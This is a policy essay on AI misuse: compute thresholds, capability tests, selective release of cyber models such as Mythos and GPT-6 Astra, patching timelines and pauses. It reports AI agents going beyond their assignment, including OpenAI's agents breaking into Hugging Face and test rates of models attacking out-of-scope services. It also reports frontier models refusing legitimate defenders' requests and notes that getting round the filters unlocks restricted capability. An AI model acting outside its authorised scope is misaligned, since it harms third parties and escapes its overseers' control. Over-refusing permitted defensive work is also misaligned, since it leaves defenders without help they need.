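In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies that target the frontier from those that target a fixed capability. Export controls can plausibly limit who builds clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop someone from putting eight GPUs in a basement, which may eventually be enough for a capability that once needed a huge cluster. Toner told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there had been very little agreement on what the American controls were for, which makes it hard to say whether they are working.

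Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud providers check who rents their chips, watch for suspicious activity and shut down models that are causing harm. They point out that Amazon's cloud business has already refused a customer it considered harmful, when it cut off the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Identity checks work best for large rentals, because few companies can supply 100,000 connected chips, but someone who rents three H100s to run a stolen model is hard to tell apart from thousands of ordinary customers.

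A model on the user's own hardware avoids these checks altogether, as Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out.

Limits on publication protect a method for longer if the product doesn't reveal that the method works. Rivals knew what to look for as soon as OpenAI announced o1. Limits on publication also don't stop engineers from taking what they know to a new employer.

### Why a fixed compute threshold stops working

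Training compute is a convenient basis for a law, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before it starts. But if the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of *a* each year, a capability that takes C operations today will take C/aᵗ after t years. For a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today:

| Yearly software gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
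|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 10-fold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 20-fold | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, which is the best estimate, a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP covers the first developer to reach that capability but may not cover one that repeats it a month later. At October's rent for an H100, the price of the training run falls from $192 million to $1.9 million within two years.

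DeepSeek's V4 Pro roughly matched GPT-5, possibly with less training compute than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-5's estimated training compute is far above the threshold, while V4 Pro's is just under it. The estimate for V4 Pro is too rough to establish whether it is below the threshold, and the European Commission can also designate models that are. But the next developer to match GPT-5 will probably use well under 10²⁵ FLOP.

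A fixed training-compute threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. The leaders' training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a threshold meant only for them would have to rise at the same rate. A threshold meant for a fixed capability would have to fall tenfold a year. A single threshold cannot serve both purposes, because after two years the two would differ by a factor of 2,500.

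### Possible repairs

If legislators lowered the threshold every year, they would eventually put a large number of presumably harmless models under scrutiny. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP would already have covered more than a hundred models by 2024. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up suspecting anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Even a low threshold would miss small biological models like the early AlphaFold.

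A regulator could instead test what a model can do, for example whether it can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. This measures the danger much more directly. However, the test comes after training, when someone could already steal the weights. A model can also become more dangerous after it passes the test. Further training alone turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can train it further. The regulator also has to know that a model exists in order to test it.

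A third option is to regulate companies, for instance those that spend more than a certain amount on AI research. Such rules could cover security, internal use of unreleased models and later rounds of training, and a company couldn't escape them by training more efficiently. However, the rules would not cover a small developer that reproduces an old capability for $2 million.

Rules for companies therefore suit frontier developers, and capability tests suit models intended for wide release. Using both seems better than continually adjusting a compute threshold. Overseeing the leaders also helps with followers, because governments can learn from a leader's test results what other developers will be able to do later. For this reason, Heim and Pilz recommend that governments require leading developers to report worrying results.

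### Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Two leading developers have tried releasing their strongest cyber capabilities only to selected users. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software first.

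Access widened within weeks. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that about 150 more organisations received invitations in June, including power, water and healthcare companies. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing the preview, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* explains that Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the preview's restricted successor, but its safeguards pass requests on some topics to a weaker model.

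In October Anthropic merged its access programmes into one with three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes them:

- Defense Access is for teams that investigate break-ins, study malware and confirm flaws in systems they run.
- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Individual researchers can't currently apply.
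- Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for organisations that test critical systems such as power grids and flight control.

Anthropic tested how much these settings matter by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multistage attacks five times each. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and 34 succeeded. The restriction is in the filters, not the model, so anyone who gets round the filters has nearly everything the restricted-access version offers.

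The newest version, Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November for approved security and life-science organisations, according to TrustList's software directory page *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Since 30 November, verified security teams in the US public sector have also been able to use it on Amazon's cloud for government work, according to Anthropic's announcement *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

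OpenAI took a similar course with GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that the public would get the model but only a limited group of testers would have its full hacking abilities. On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) says that selected customers in the top tier of OpenAI's access programme will get GPT-6 Cyber first, and that OpenAI plans to extend it to everyone in that tier.

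Neither company had such a capability to itself for long. On 7 May, a month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI offered its own cyber model to vetted defenders. According to a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), the model was roughly as good as Mythos, though Mythos scored slightly higher on one major test. Withholding a model doesn't delay a rival that is already training something similar.

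Mozilla's work on Firefox suggests that Anthropic withheld a real advance in Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found with the model, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. One critic doubts that Anthropic withheld much. flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that free software running on two older public Claude models produced eight findings in two minutes for $0.75, and that two of them matched Anthropic's showcase. This is weaker evidence, because two matches are not many and a flaw is easier to find once someone has announced where it is.

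### What a few months' head start achieves

Defenders with early access have thousands of flaws to repair, so how quickly they can repair them matters as much as how quickly they find them. Finding them has become fairly quick. One analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight systems in 12 days, work that the firm says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

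Repairs take much longer. A page of statistics from Anthropic (2026) shows what had happened by 22 May to the flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source software:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 |
| Repaired | 97 |

Many of the reports were recent, so the share of repairs was bound to be low. By October, Anthropic's partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, and its own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of these had been rated high or critical. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* adds that Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. The Italian site Punto Informatico's *Anthropic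 espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that more than 9,300 patches have been released so far.

Defenders have released about 1,550 patches a month since April. If open-weight models keep their usual distance from the long-run trend, they will reach Mythos Preview's level in May or June 2027. At the same pace, defenders would have released 20,000 to 22,000 patches by then. If each patch repaired one serious flaw, that would be enough for about two thirds of the 33,000. If open-weight models had instead caught up after seven months, defenders would have repaired only a third.

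These shares are rough. It is unclear which flaws the 9,300 patches repaired, and a company that fixes its own servers doesn't need to release a patch. On the other hand, the count of serious flaws is probably too low, and a released patch protects only those who install it.

Repairing only some flaws still helps, because many serious attacks need several flaws in a row. If defenders have repaired two thirds of the flaws at random, an attack that needs one particular flaw has a 1 in 3 chance of working, while an attack that needs three particular flaws has a 1 in 27 chance (about 4 percent). Attackers' real chances are better than this because they can look for a new combination among the remaining flaws, but that takes more work.

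Each stronger model starts another round of finding and repairing flaws. After Mozilla had repaired the flaws that earlier models found, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more that Mozilla rated high severity. It also helped OpenAI's researchers write working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. Defenders therefore need to stay ahead of attackers with each new generation of models and keep enough people working on repairs.

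Defenders would now probably benefit more from extra staff to verify and fix flaws than from a model that is even better at finding them. TechRadar's *After one month, most partners have each found hundreds* says that the bottleneck has moved to verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. Epoch AI found that after the Mythos announcement, the number of serious flaws published in a month rose to more than 3.5 times the previous record. Everyone who runs the affected software has to keep up with the patches.

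### Preparing for the spread

Toner accepts that AI may soon help people attack power grids or make dangerous pathogens, but she doubts that governments can keep such capabilities scarce for more than a few years. She would use the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, to prepare. Operators of critical infrastructure could improve their security, and governments could stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and control access to the materials needed to make a pathogen. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already made a similar case for reducing the harm caused by a given level of diffusion.

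Developers can give defenders more time to prepare by delaying open releases, and forecasters can do so by warning of a capability before the leader reaches it. If a warning comes six months early and followers are seven months behind the leader, defenders have 13 months to prepare.

That could still be far too little for a new vaccine. Toner admits that her approach might fail, especially if several threats arrive within a few years or a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She replies that trying to block access indefinitely would be more invasive and less effective. This is convincing for software, where a year of repairs makes a real difference, but less so for biology, where a long delay might be the only protection available for a while.

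The main alternative is standing nonproliferation, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's founder Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. Toner summarises their three measures: track advanced chips, lock down the weights of models that people could misuse, and build safeguards into models to keep them from helping attackers. These measures depend on governments keeping control of what an attacker needs. But the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, so governments would have to watch more and more people. Supporters can reply that even an imperfect barrier is worth a lot if one attack could kill millions. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own position.

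### Resilience, a halt, or open release

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 for resilience instead of restriction, because defences near the point of harm, such as secure software, can work no matter who has the model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that nuclear nonproliferation required inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was enforceable partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and AI has no equally lasting bottleneck.

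The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build* (2025) similarly argues that export controls can't keep up with something so cheap to copy, and proposes AI systems that learn what normal activity looks like and respond to anything unusual. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* also predicts that security will depend increasingly on hardening the systems people use. A drawback of automated defences is that they may need access to private messages and sensitive networks.

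A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, objected that society may need temporary nonproliferation very soon, and cited Project Glasswing. The objection is fair, since resilience takes time to build. But a supporter of resilience can accept a short delay if someone uses the time to make repairs and the delay doesn't become permanent.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants an international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its November 2025 proposal would limit the size of training runs and restrict some AI research. The proposal is based on the premise that superintelligence would be dangerous whoever built it, so preparing for misuse isn't enough. Toner, too, is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

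Restricting research would also make compute limits last longer. If it slowed software progress from tenfold to twofold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would take 3.3 years to fall tenfold instead of one. But some countries might refuse to join the agreement or cheat. MIRI's team compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition and has studied whether developers could secretly spread a training run over many sites. Pilz and colleagues also think a long pause could require global coordination and strict oversight of computing, but they warn full control might still be impossible. The proposal deals with more routes than any of the others but is the hardest to put into practice.

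Supporters of open release argue either that wide access helps more people than it harms or that restrictions will fail anyway. Toner agrees with much of the second argument but points out that the danger remains even if restrictions don't work. Releasing weights is also irreversible. Supporters can reply that people defending against attacks need models that won't refuse their requests, and that a new release adds little risk if people can already download something equally capable. That reply works for most open-weight models, but not for the first one with a new dangerous capability.

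### When a leader slows down

A leader that pauses alone stays ahead only until its closest rival catches up. In May, Anthropic's closest rival was about a month behind it on cyber tasks, according to a comparison in Axios. A leader can therefore pause briefly without losing its lead. In August, OpenAI stopped some internal work with Astra until it could meet stricter security rules, according to ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*. By 1 September, it was preparing a broad release.

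If all the American leaders paused together, they would have to worry about followers abroad, who were six to eight months behind in 2026. Such a pause could last somewhat longer than the lag, because followers would have less to copy. Suppose the leaders' whole advantage is ten times the compute, and the followers' training compute grows fivefold a year. If the followers' own research makes training *a* times more efficient each year, they catch up after

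ln 10 / (ln 5 + ln a)

years. That is 17 months if they invent nothing (a = 1), 10 months if they make threefold progress without help, and 7 months if they make tenfold progress. A year's pause could therefore preserve the lead or lose it, depending on how much followers rely on the leaders' ideas.

Anthropic's policy now reflects this limit. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards weren't good enough, but dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes sense for one company, since a rival with fewer safeguards might take the lead if it paused. But if the leading companies are only a month apart and all adopt the same condition, none of them will have to pause.

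In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "an extra year or two". American companies would lose their lead in all three of these cases if they paused for two years, and could keep it through a one-year pause only in the most favourable case. The rest of the time would have to come from an agreement with China or a longer lead.

If training compute grows fivefold a year, software progress is tenfold a year and methods spread at once, the leaders would need 50 times their followers' compute, instead of ten times, to create a year's lead. A two-year lead would take 2,500 times, which no plausible export control could achieve. Meanwhile, the companies have kept releasing stronger cyber models. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* appeared less than two months after Amodei's call, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 followed four days later.

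A pause also does not remove capabilities that leading developers have already reached. Followers keep getting closer to matching them, though perhaps more slowly. But a pause gives defenders time to work on the dangers of those capabilities before a more capable model creates new ones.

### The costs of restriction

Restrictions can keep out defenders as well as attackers. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from frontier models. After OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the people responding to the attack couldn't use frontier models, according to a security engineer quoted by ITPro. OpenAI has since introduced a tier with fewer blocks for this kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that approved security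 companies can now build the restricted models into services for their clients. Smaller organisations may get some of the benefit this way, but only through a company OpenAI has approved.

Selective release also gives a few companies a lot of power. Anthropic decides which organisations can use its strongest cyber model, and reviews applicants for the top tier with the US government. A foreign power company may therefore need American approval to use the best tool for testing its own network. Large technology companies were among the first to get Mythos Preview, while most small firms had to wait. Anthropic also collects details of thousands of unrepaired flaws, which would be very valuable to a thief.

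Outsiders can't easily check what a restricted model does. Most of the figures on Mythos come from Anthropic and its partners, which have an interest in showing that the programme works. To make later checks possible, Anthropic has published cryptographic hashes for many unrepaired flaws. Each hash is a short code computed from the description of a flaw. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. A match proves that Anthropic had the description when it published the hash, but not that the flaw is serious.

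Finally, restricting other people's access does not prevent accidents at the developer itself. In a test that tempted models to attack a service outside their assignment, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds in 99.93 percent of runs without special safety instructions, compared with 94.49 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. With those instructions, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds in every run. But OpenAI's test in July involved about 1,200 agents. If each independently had a 0.07 percent chance of going out of bounds, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9993¹²⁰⁰, or 57 percent.
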